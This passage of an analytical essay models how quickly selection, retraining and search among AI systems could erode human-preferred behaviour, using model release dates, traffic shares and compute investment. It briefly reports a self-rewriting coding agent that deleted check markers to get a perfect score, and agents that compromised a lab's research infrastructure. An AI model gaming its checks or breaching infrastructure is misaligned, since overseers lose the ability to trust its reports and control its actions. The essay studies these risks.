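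Testing more variants per generation brings diminishing returns. The time to reach 1% of the loss falls from 6.2 generations with one variant to 3.9 with ten and about 3.7 with twenty, because no single variant can close more than half of the gap. Ten variants tested in parallel take as long as one, so the extra search saves calendar time. OpenAI gained speed this way when it ran some 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. If the operator has to test variants one after another, each generation takes longer, and past some point more search slows the line down.

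The ranking of the three mechanisms depends on the generous assumptions that every attempt at learning or search moves in the right direction and that the evaluator always recognises the best variant. In practice, retraining sometimes makes a model worse. The ranking also depends on a fixed rate of learning, whereas a system that gets better at improving itself would speed up over time.

### Search towards the wrong target

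In the last part of the paper, Lo and Zhao drop the assumption of a perfect evaluator and suppose that the evaluator favours a different behaviour from the one the environment rewards. Search and learning then pull the line towards the evaluator's target. Lo and Zhao prove that, by the evaluator's measure, the line improves exactly as fast as it would with a correct target, and that more variants make it improve faster. But its true loss never reaches zero, and searching harder makes it settle on the wrong behaviour sooner.

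The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. One of its agents was checked for claiming to use tools it hadn't used, and it got a perfect score by deleting the markers the check relied on, without fixing the problem.

In the model, the population eventually recovers because the line with the right behaviour keeps an advantage and slowly outgrows the misled one, but this can take extremely long. With the earlier numbers, if the evaluator aims for a 50–50 split instead of the correct 60–40, the misled line gets close to its target within about six generations. The correct line, starting at one in 10,000, then has an advantage of 0.020 and needs about 460 generations to reach one half. If the evaluator aims for 55–45, the advantage drops to 0.005 and the wait rises to about 1,800 generations. Smaller mistakes therefore last longer. A mistake that barely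 affects growth can still matter a great deal to the people it affects, because the harm to them need not be proportional to the number of copies a line loses.

This recovery fixes an evaluator's mistake only when the outside world rewards what people want, because the "right" behaviour in the model is whatever makes a line grow fastest. If customers reward agents that close orders quickly, selection moves the population towards closing orders quickly, regardless of what the developer wants or what would serve the customers in the long term.

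### How long a learned rule lasts

Agents that can learn good conduct can also unlearn it, and how quickly they do so depends on how they remember. Brennan and colleagues model a line that learned a rule among people and then moves to a training environment that rewards only finished tasks. The line keeps a running count of how often each action earned a reward. After 1,000 encounters in which people rewarded good conduct, it takes another 1,000 of the opposite kind before half of the line's copies break the rule, but after only ten such encounters, ten opposite ones are enough.

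The first violations come much sooner than the reversal. If an evaluator checks one randomly chosen copy at each encounter, it will more likely than not have caught a violation by the 37th encounter for the well-taught line and by the fourth for the other. A hundred times as many lessons delay the reversal a hundredfold but the first likely detection only about ninefold. Checking many copies at each encounter brings that detection forward by a factor equal to the square root of the number checked. For the well-taught line, more than 900 encounters separate the first likely warning from the loss of the majority.

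That margin exists only if the line remembers everything. Brennan and colleagues also consider a forgetful learner, which moves a tenth of the way towards whatever the latest encounter rewarded. Even after unlimited good lessons, half of its copies break the rule after seven bad ones. The first violation, which serves as the warning, probably appears at the fifth bad lesson, two encounters before that reversal.

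It is unclear which kind of memory AI developers are building. Brennan and colleagues found similar effects in small neural networks but do not claim that deployed language models work the same way. They also note, citing Lo and Zhang, that selection can favour forgetful learners when the environment keeps changing, because old lessons go out of date. If so, a fast-moving market may select against the memory that makes good conduct last.

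### Why the same model gives both 50 generations and 2,200

Even without learning, estimates of how fast good behaviour erodes differ enormously. One model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* produces both a fast and a slow example. In some generations, a failure hits every copy of a line at once, perhaps because of a flaw in shared parameters or a loss of power, and people then decide which copies to restore. Helping people slows a copy's growth in normal times, but copies that help may be restored first. Helping is therefore a kind of insurance, and the type that grows fastest usually helps only some of the time.

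Lo and Zhao's Lemma B.1, which implies that the expected wait is at least the time the simple formula gives, also describes how selection changes such a population. The best type eventually wins if it is present at all. Over many generations, the log of the ratio between two types follows the difference in their average growth, plus random swings that grow with the square root of time.

Because swings grow only with the square root of the number of generations, anyone watching a trend will at first see swings larger than the trend itself. For the 60–40 line and its 40–60 rival, the accumulated advantage takes 24 generations to match a typical swing, and even then there is about one chance in nine that the better type has lost ground. This kind of luck affects every copy of a line in the same way, so a million copies that went through the same 24 generations give no better evidence than a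 thousand.

In the fast example, people stop favouring helpful systems and restore all systems equally. Suppose that helping reduces a system's growth by 5% in each generation and that failures are rare. The ratio of a type that always helps to a type that never helps is then multiplied by 0.95 each generation. After 50 generations, it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, times its starting value. A helpful type that starts with a 99% share falls to 88%, and one that starts with 90% falls to 41%.

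The slow example is the simulation described earlier, in which restrictions on replication end. Lo and Zhao started with 101 types, from never helpful to always helpful. They used penalties and rewards to push the population towards helping for 40 generations, then removed both. The median times for the average to come within five percentage points of its final level ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations.

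The difference comes from the shape of the growth curve. In the fast example, two extreme types compete and the gap between their growth rates never narrows, so *s* stays at 0.051. In the simulation, selection acts among similar types, and the growth curve is almost flat near the best one. In another illustration from the same paper, failures occur in 5% of generations, helping reduces growth by 10%, people restore only helpful copies, and the best type helps half of the time. A type that always helps falls behind the best type by 0.017 per generation, while one that helps 55% of the time falls behind by only 0.00025. Starting from equal numbers, the best type outnumbers the type that always helps by ten to one after about 140 generations, but takes about 9,300 to do the same against the 55% type.

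So a population can shed its most helpful types fairly soon and then take ages over the last few percentage points. For someone worried about a majority, the early part is what counts, and the 600 to 2,200 generations overstate how long people could rely on the old behaviour. The flat top also depends on copies acting independently. When all copies of a line act together, the line can't spread its bets. Lo and Zhao show that growth then changes in proportion to how often the line helps, so the best type is usually one of the extremes, and the slow final approach largely disappears. (They also study penalties and support that arrives late, both of which change the advantage itself.)

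### What this means in years

The table converts the results into calendar time. All of them rest on parameters chosen for illustration.

| Result | Generations | One a day | One a week | One every three months | One a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with one variant cuts the loss to 1% | 6.2 | 6 days | 6 weeks | 19 months | 6 years |
| Inherited learning does the same | 22 | 3 weeks | 5 months | 5.5 years | 22 years |
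| Selection alone does the same | 145 | 5 months | 2.8 years | 36 years | 145 years |
| Helpful type's ratio to its rival falls to 0.077 | 50 | 7 weeks | 1 year | 12.5 years | 50 years |
| Quickest simulated adjustment | 600 | 20 months | 11.5 years | 150 years | 600 years |
| Slowest simulated adjustment | 2,200 | 6 years | 42 years | 550 years | 2,200 years |

In their work on coevolution, Lo and Zhao treat one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and put its length at three months to a year. Under that definition, only the last two columns apply, and even the fastest result for selection without learning takes more than 12 years. The daily and weekly columns suit agents that an operator tests and copies every day or every week.

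Reading across a row while holding everything else fixed can mislead, because the cost of helping and the chance of a failure are per-cycle quantities, as Lo and Zhao note. Dividing a year into more rounds changes nothing by itself, as with the purchasing company's daily additions. The fall to 0.077 takes one year only if each weekly round imposes the full 5%.

Nobody has measured these costs for a real AI system. Lo and Zhao call their parameter ranges illustrative and their thresholds theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. They know of no record of past events that would allow an estimate of the chance of a shared failure. The three models also share an author and a framework, so their agreement adds little independent support. The conclusion that retraining acts faster than selection is more reliable than the dates, because retraining can change a whole line within a few rounds,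 while selection among fixed types takes effect only after rare ones multiply. A developer could check which process is causing a change by comparing a line's behaviour before and after each retraining, with the mix of lines held constant.

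## How fast AI systems are copied, revised and replaced

How long AI generations take depends on what counts as a generation, so 50 of them can last seven weeks or 50 years. An operator can start another copy of an agent in seconds, while the research behind a new base model can take two years. Rewriting prompts, retraining models and moving customers to new versions take lengths of time between those two, and each of these cycles passes on different things.

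The table lists five cycles. The two-month and 12-to-21-month figures and the range for coding versions are based on release dates. The other durations are rough estimates, because operators rarely publish them.

| Cycle | Length of one round | What carries over | What can vary | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting another instance | Seconds | Parameters and instructions | Nothing | The operator's budget and demand |
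| Revising a prompt or stored memory | Minutes to weeks | Parameters and most of the text | Instructions, notes, examples | The operator, or the agents themselves |
| Fine-tuning or distilling | Hours to weeks; OpenAI's coding versions came 1 to 39 days after the base model | Most parameters, or only the behaviour | Skills, tone, habits | The developer or a customer |
| Releasing a new model | About two months within a line | Data and methods, sometimes the base model | Any trait | The developer, then customers |
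| Retiring an old model | 12 to 21 months after launch | Nothing, though the developer may store the parameters | Nothing | The developer |

### Copies, notes and retrained versions

Copies of one model with the same instructions are identical, so starting more of them raises their share of all agents but adds no variation. If the purchasing company doubles its first line of agents overnight, that line's share goes up, but no agent behaves in a new way.

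The seconds a copy needs to start are also a poor guide to how fast a population grows, because money, chips and useful work run out first. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The ratio had at least tripled in 11 weeks, which is fast but millions of times slower than the start-up time would allow.

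Variation can enter through the text an agent works from, which includes the standing instructions in its prompt and the notes it keeps in memory between tasks. OpenAI's release notes describe a service, in public beta since September 10, 2026, that keeps an agent's session going over many turns and compresses its history. Suppose one of the purchasing agents writes a note that a certain supplier never has hidden fees, so checking is a waste of time. If the other agents read the same notes, they may all skip the check by the afternoon. If the company also copies the notes of the agents that close the most orders, variation, inheritance and selection all occur within a day, without any change to the model's parameters.

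How often this happens in deployed systems is unknown and, at least for prompts, is getting harder for a developer to see. OpenAI said it would end its service for storing reusable prompts on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move their prompts into their own code.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Distillation trains a new model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another model's output, so it can pass on behaviour without copying parameters. OpenAI's specialised coding versions give a rough idea of the pace. According to endoflife.date, an independent site that tracks software lifecycles, the coding version of GPT-5 came out 39 days after the base model. The gap was seven days for GPT-5.2 and one day for GPT-5.1. These gaps understate the development time, since a developer can start on a specialised version long before it releases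 the base model.

Traits that customers add this way don't last long on their own. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with their base model, and from January 6, 2027, even existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform. A company that had trained its agents to look for hidden fees would then have to restore the habit some other way, probably with a prompt, each time the base model changed. The shutdown rule also makes copies fail together, since thousands of customers may have fine-tuned the same base model in different directions and would all lose their versions on the same day.

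### Releases and retirements since 2025

Developers sell access to their models through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. The next table shows when three lines of models entered the API and when they leave it. The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which gives each active model's earliest possible retirement date, a year after its launch. For the three Opus models from 2025, the table uses the date in the model's name as the launch date, though it can be a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's shutdown dates come from the company, and its launch dates come from endoflife.date.

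| Model | Released | Days since the previous one | Leaves the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | | June 15, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | 83 | Aug 5, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 1, 2025 | 88 | Jan 22, 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | 96 | Not before Feb 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 16, 2026 | 70 | Not before Apr 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 | Not before May 2027 |
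| Claude Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 57 | Not before July 2027 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sept 22, 2026 | 60 | Not before Sept 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | | Not before June 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 1, 2026 | 84 | Not before Sept 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 9, 2026 | 69 | Not before Nov 2027 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | | Dec 11, 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 12, 2025 | 97 | Apr 1, 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | 29 | No date yet |
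| GPT-5.4 | Mar 5, 2026 | 84 | No date yet |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 23, 2026 | 49 | No date yet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 77 | No date yet |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 3, 2026 | 56 | No date yet |
| GPT-6 Sol | Sept 22, 2026 | 19 | No date yet |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Sept 29, 2026 | 7 | No date yet |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Nov 17, 2026 | 49 | No date yet |

Most releases come six weeks to three months after the previous one, which is faster than the three-month minimum that Lo and Zhao assumed. At the average pace of the last four Opus releases, one every 57 days, the 50 generations in their fast example would take almost eight years instead of twelve and a half.

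But a model can take much longer to make than the interval between two releases. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol, so the two projects must have overlapped. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-5.5 came at the end of a two-year research effort. The Decoder suggests that GPT-5.5 could become the foundation for a series of later models, as GPT-4o did for the reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini. If so, traits from the base model may persist through many releases, while traits from later training can change every couple of months.

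Anthropic now retires its models sooner after release. Claude 1.0 was available for 20 months, from March 2023 to November 2024, according to endoflife.date. Claude Opus 3 lasted 22 months and Haiku 3 lasted 25, but the 2025 Claude models with retirement dates have lifespans of 12 to 15 months. Anthropic announced Claude 2's retirement six months ahead, but now gives about 60 days' notice. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available to the public.

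Anthropic has committed to preserving the parameters of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again. A retired line has a share of zero but isn't extinct in the biological sense, because its owner could start it again.

How long a model stays available depends on where it is offered. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from its chatbot ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. That was four months after launch, but the model stays in the API for almost 17 months.

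### How fast a new model takes over

Developers rarely publish how traffic divides between old and new models, but at least one figure is available for GPT-4o. *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (ypyl, 2026) reports that GPT-4o accounted for only 0.1% of daily traffic when OpenAI announced in late January 2026 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT. GPT-5 had come out about 25 weeks earlier.

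GPT-4o's share just before the launch of GPT-5 isn't public, so the calculation needs an assumption. Suppose it was one half. The log odds then fell from zero to −6.91 in 25 weeks, which gives the newer models together an advantage of

*s* = 6.91/25 ≈ 0.28 per week

or about 14 per year. If GPT-4o started at 20%, the advantage is 11 or 12 per year, and if it started at 90%, it is 19. Rounding matters less here. A true final share anywhere between 0.05% and 0.15% would shift the middle estimate by less than 1.5. Even the lowest of these figures is more than 20 times the advantage of detergents over soap in Japan, the fastest case on Fisher and Pry's list.

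Two data points can't show whether the decline was steady, and it probably wasn't. GPT-4o had become a menu option, so much of its decline may reflect OpenAI's choice of which model to offer first. On February 13 OpenAI took it off the menu, and its share in ChatGPT dropped to zero, which no constant *s* can produce.

An advantage of 14 a year measures a product's success, which doesn't by itself show whether a value trait is spreading. If GPT-5 flattered users as much as GPT-4o did, the share of ChatGPT traffic handled by flattering models would have stayed the same even as nearly all of it moved to GPT-5. To measure the trait's advantage, someone would have to test every model for it and compare, at two dates, the share of traffic handled by models that have it. If models that flatter handled 60% of traffic in January and 65% in July, the trait's advantage would be 0.43 a year, regardless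 of how many products came and went in between.

Some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that the model's training had made it prone to flatter users and mirror their emotions, and that the campaign was itself evidence of this problem. If the critic is right, the trait helped GPT-4o keep some of its users, but the model still lost almost all of its share.

Market share moves more slowly between developers than between two versions of one product. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. The natural logarithms of these growth factors differ by 0.9 to 1.2 a year. At that rate, the faster-growing company would go from a quarter to half of the pair's combined revenue in about a year. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing this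 fast once it has most of the revenue.

### Are the cycles getting shorter?

The time between releases has shortened for some model lines but not others. The first three intervals between Anthropic's Opus models averaged 89 days, and the next four averaged 57. Its mid-sized Sonnet models came about every four and a half months until June 2026, and the next one came after only 90 days. The last two intervals between its small Haiku models were almost identical, at 358 and 357 days. OpenAI's main versions came every 70 days on average from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and every 61 days from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after that.

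Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, credited both the faster launch schedule and the lab's growing capabilities to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help people design, train and debug their successors.

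A month earlier, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some components while people remained involved. The two accounts can be reconciled because the four models are variants of one generation that trade speed against depth, and a lab can launch several variants in quick succession even if the whole research process takes as long as before. The burst also followed a long gap. Argon was Google's first proprietary model above its light "Flash" class in over seven months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

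Outsiders have trouble predicting such dates. Argon's general release came five months before the 10th percentile of the August forecast by FutureSearch.

Evidence that AI speeds up research is stronger than evidence that it speeds up releases. In November OpenAI followed up its September report with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that OpenAI still considers people central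 to the work.

The most detailed outside assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the rest concerns tasks with clear answers, a limitation that Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) stresses.

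People disagree about what these numbers imply for the future. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues from a naive extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of task length with what agents do inside the labs. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates imply tasks 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents manage, and 41 times as long as those Google's manage. This comparison is a good reason to distrust any release schedule derived from benchmarks, but it doesn't contradict METR's finding, which concerns the speed of progress rather than the length of tasks.

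Faster research need not shorten the release cycle. A lab that learns twice as much per month can release twice as often, or release at the same pace with bigger changes each time. Bigger changes would still matter for values, since each release could move a trait further. Labs can also test more variants before each release. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. In Lo and Zhao's model of search, more variants help only if the evaluator is looking for the right thing.

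### What slows the cycles

Training and its safeguards take time, but less than one might expect. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. GPT-6 Astra still came out on September 3, 56 days after its predecessor.

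On August 7, OpenAI limited work on its model Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%, making up for about 85% of the fall. Restricting one model can therefore speed up work on others, and whether that helps or hurts depends on the traits of those other models.

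Evaluation adds weeks to the work of releasing a model. Google's report on Argon covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and includes tests by outside organisations. Selected users had access to Argon by September 30, and everyone else got it on October 13. Some evaluation can run alongside training, so it doesn't necessarily lengthen the interval between releases by the full time it takes.

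Customers also slow the replacement of old models, because switching can involve testing as well as changing a setting. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 on its office automation platform would fail after that date unless their owners switched models. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both the old and new models and compare output, delay and cost before moving any real traffic. It promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns call for faster retirement, but it gave only three months for GPT-4o.

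Contracts can keep a model in use for longer. OpenAI lets some developers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, began automatically upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments on March 9, 2026, according to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, but moved the deadline for other deployment types to October 1. Customers whose deployments are upgraded automatically can't delay the change or reject the new model's behaviour.

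### Which cycle matters for values

The fastest cycle of copying, revision or replacement sets the pace of value displacement only if values vary among the systems in that cycle and something selects among the variants. Starting identical copies of a system adds no new variation. It can change the shares of existing versions within minutes, but once one version makes up the whole population, further copying doesn't change the population's values.

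Shared notes and prompts could meet both conditions within a day. A habit that spread through copied notes would then have daily generations, and with an advantage of 0.01 it would grow from a 1% share to half in 15 months. Only measurements in each deployment could show whether any operator runs its agents this way, and whether the habits that spread are value traits rather than tricks for filling in forms. An operator can easily break this cycle by wiping the notes.

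For now, the best evidence of value traits changing comes from releases. Claude Opus 5 came out 24 days after Sonnet 5 and cheated far less in the tests by Ozer and colleagues. But the models differ in size, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. If each release gave an unwanted trait an advantage of 0.1 over its rival, the trait would take 46 releases to go from 1% to 50%, or about seven years at the recent Opus pace.

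A trait can spread much faster when a developer makes a model that has it the new default. With an advantage of 14 a year, the middle estimate for GPT-4o's successors, the new model goes from 1% of a product's traffic to half in under four months, and all its traits spread with it. This requires only that the developer change the default and customers accept it, even if agents don't compete with each other. The next release can remove the trait and reach the same customers just as quickly.

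Most selection in this cycle happens before launch, when a lab decides which experiments to continue. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents at Google already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. If agents begin to choose which variants survive, a generation could become as short as one experiment, and the release dates in the table would no longer show how long a generation lasts.

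## How fast capital is reinvested

However quickly new agents can be started, somebody has to buy the chips they run on. Once the carriers of a value trait have used all the compute they can pay for, their numbers can grow only as fast as their budgets. If budgets and hardware grow more slowly than new agents can be started, they may determine how fast AI selection displaces human values.

A holding of capital grows according to

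growth rate = reinvested fraction × return − depreciation

where the return is what the capital earns in a year and depreciation is the fraction that wears out or becomes obsolete. Suppose two funds own data centres that earn 15% a year and lose 5% to depreciation. The first fund reinvests everything and grows by 10%. The second pays a fifth of its earnings to the people it serves and grows by 7%. The first fund has an advantage of about 0.028 a year, although it manages its data centres no better. To keep up, the second would have to earn 18.75%.

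In this equation, paying people is a cost. A fund that exists to support people eventually has to pay them, while an AI-run fund that nobody draws on could reinvest everything forever.

When the gap in returns is small, the faster-growing holding takes a long time to catch up. If two holdings reinvest all their returns, one that earns 12% a year after depreciation has an advantage of ln(1.12/1.10), or 0.018, over one that earns 10%. It would take about 255 years to go from 1% to half of their combined capital. By then it would have grown more than a trillionfold, so returns would have to fall long before. But even at returns of 4% and 2%, it would take about 237 years, because the time depends on the gap between the returns. A holding that doubles every year has an advantage of 0.29 over one that grows by 50%, and would take about 16 years.

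### Growing out of profits

The cost formula that explained the regular curves of technological substitution comes from a balance of money. In Peterka's model, whatever a producer spends on new capacity has to come from its own surplus or from outside:

α × dP/dt = P(p − c) + q

Here P is yearly output, α is the capital needed for one more unit of yearly output, p is the price, c is the unit cost including depreciation and taxes, and q is outside money. A technology needs outside money to start from nothing, but Peterka assumes that an established one has to "live and grow on its own account", so q averages zero.

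The earlier formula covered two types that need the same capital per unit. When they need different amounts, the growth rate of the whole industry, ρ, also matters:

α₂g₂ − α₁g₁ = (c₁ + ρα₁) − (c₂ + ρα₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the logarithmic growth rates of the two types' shares. The faster the industry grows, the more it helps to need little capital, because each reinvested dollar then buys more capacity.

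For AI, the cost of data centres gives a rough value for α. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, built for Anthropic, at $35 billion. It has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, so the cost is about $50,000 per H100-equivalent.

Suppose agents that check contracts need 10% more compute for the same work than agents that skip the checks, and running and replacing an H100-equivalent costs $15,000 a year. Both numbers are illustrative. For each unit of work, the careful agents need $55,000 of capital instead of $50,000 and cost $16,500 a year instead of $15,000. If total compute stays constant, the careless agents take about 155 years to go from 1% to half. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that total compute has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since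 2022. If that growth continued, the careless agents would take about 31 years. Compute can't keep growing that fast for three decades, so under these assumptions the time is between 31 and 155 years.

Customers can cancel the careless type's advantage by paying more for careful work. Peterka subtracts from a producer's cost any extra amount that buyers will pay for better quality. With constant total compute, the careless type stops gaining if customers pay $1,500 a year more for each unit of careful work. With 3.3-fold growth, they would have to pay almost $7,500 more, because every careful agent also ties up capital that could have gone into expansion.

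By the same arithmetic, it is hard for one type to displace another quickly on cost alone. If both need the same capital, one type needs a growth-rate advantage of 4.6 per year to go from a 1% share to half in a year. At $50,000 per H100-equivalent, it would have to save $230,000 a year on each one, more than four times what the hardware costs.

But AI firms don't grow only out of their own profits. An owner that wanted to multiply its chips by 3.3 in a year, at $50,000 each, would have to invest $115,000 for every chip it already has, or nearly $90,000 if new chips are 30% more cost-effective. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. That is less than $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and the price may include a large premium.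 At that rent, an owner couldn't finance such growth even if it had no other costs.

The rest comes from investors and from the other businesses of large technology companies. This weakens the argument that capital slows AI selection, because a funding round can multiply a small developer's compute long before the developer has earned the money. Selection then favors whatever investors expect to pay off.

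Spinrad (1980), in *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters*, objected to Peterka's assumption on similar grounds, arguing that an industry that neither receives outside money nor pays any out resembles one in a centrally planned economy. For market economies, Spinrad preferred a model in which a technology attracts investment in proportion to its current share divided by its full cost. In this model, a newcomer's advantage is roughly the industry's growth rate times the newcomer's relative cost saving. A newcomer with a 10% cost saving takes about 39 years to grow from a 1% share to a 50% share if the industry grows 3.3-fold a year, and more than 900 years if it grows by 5% a year.

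In Spinrad's model, shares never change in an industry that doesn't grow. Spinrad doubted this result, and owners do choose again when they replace worn-out equipment. But both models imply that an AI boom speeds up selection between types with different costs.

### How slowly markets remove bad investors

Economists have long debated whether markets drive out investors who make systematic mistakes. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, modeled a market where only some investors have correct beliefs about how fast the economy will grow. If all investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs eventually lose everything, but Yan's calibrations show that the process is "excessively slow".

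Easley and Yang's *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices* uses a related model to compare an ordinary investor with a loss-averse one, who feels losses more strongly than gains and therefore avoids stocks. After 100 years, the loss-averse investor still has on average more than half of his initial share of the wealth. If he started with half the wealth, he keeps more than a quarter of it, so the ordinary investor's advantage is below 0.011 a year. A rival with that advantage would need more than 400 years to grow from 1% of the wealth to half.

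Small differences in preferences can also change which investors selection favors. In Yan's model, only the investor with the lowest "survival index" survives. The index combines the accuracy of his beliefs with his patience and attitude to risk, so an investor who is persistently and badly wrong can take over the market if his preferences differ slightly from other investors'. Easley and Yang find that being 2% more patient is enough for the loss-averse investor to win in the long run, because more patient investors save more.

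This matters for AI because more patient investors reinvest a larger fraction. People save for retirement and then spend their savings, but an AI-run fund could be programmed never to spend. It could then outgrow better-informed human investors despite earning less on each dollar. In the models, an investor can win without being wise or benefiting anyone.

Investors may also differ in how fast they learn. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) models asset markets in which relative wealth follows the accumulated difference in growth rates, so a faster learner can end up with nearly all the wealth. It adds that any reasonable way of learning has to avoid bets that risk bankruptcy in one step. An AI fund that loses all its capital ends up with no share of the wealth, however high its earlier returns were.

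Investors can lose influence much sooner than they lose wealth. Easley and Yang's loss-averse investor stays out of the stock market, so the ordinary investor alone determines the extra return on shares, even while the loss-averse investor is still rich. Similarly, investors who refused on principle to hold AI companies could have no vote in those companies from the start, yet keep most of their wealth for a century.

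### What AI capital is doing now

Capital in the AI industry grows much faster than in these models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's tripled. That 4-to-3 ratio is the same as in the example where one holding doubles while another grows by half, so the advantage is again 0.29 a year.

Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

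Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. The log odds of their combined share rose by 0.36 in seven quarters, or about 0.21 a year.

The table sets these figures beside the earlier ones for ChatGPT traffic and company revenue.

| What shifted | Faster type and slower type | Advantage per year | Time from 1% to half at that rate |
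|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic in ChatGPT | Newer models and GPT-4o | About 14 | 4 months |
| Revenue | Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.9 to 1.2 | 4 to 5 years |
| Spending on compute | Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.29 | 16 years |
| Ownership of chips | Five largest owners and all others | 0.21 | 22 years |

The rows cover different competitors and periods, and the first uses an assumed starting share, but traffic shifted far faster than revenue, and revenue shifted faster than spending on machines. Chip ownership changed at about the pace of the mid-speed industrial substitutions on Fisher and Pry's list, somewhere between paint pigments and insecticides.

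Long-lived equipment would normally slow such changes further. A steelmaker with 30-year-old furnaces can't change its technology quickly. OpenAI rents most of its chips under long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. But during a boom, old equipment soon becomes a minority of the total. If the world's compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, 70% of it is then less than a year old, and a buyer who started with nothing and bought every new chip would own that 70%.

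Building and installing capacity adds some delay. In spring 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to start earning income from hardware after it was delivered, but by the end of that year it took only weeks. The highest power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The number of agents can also grow faster than the number of chips. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A forecast based only on chips would miss more than a third of that growth in logarithmic terms, though any kind of agent can use the extra capacity.

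#### When the faster type runs out of room

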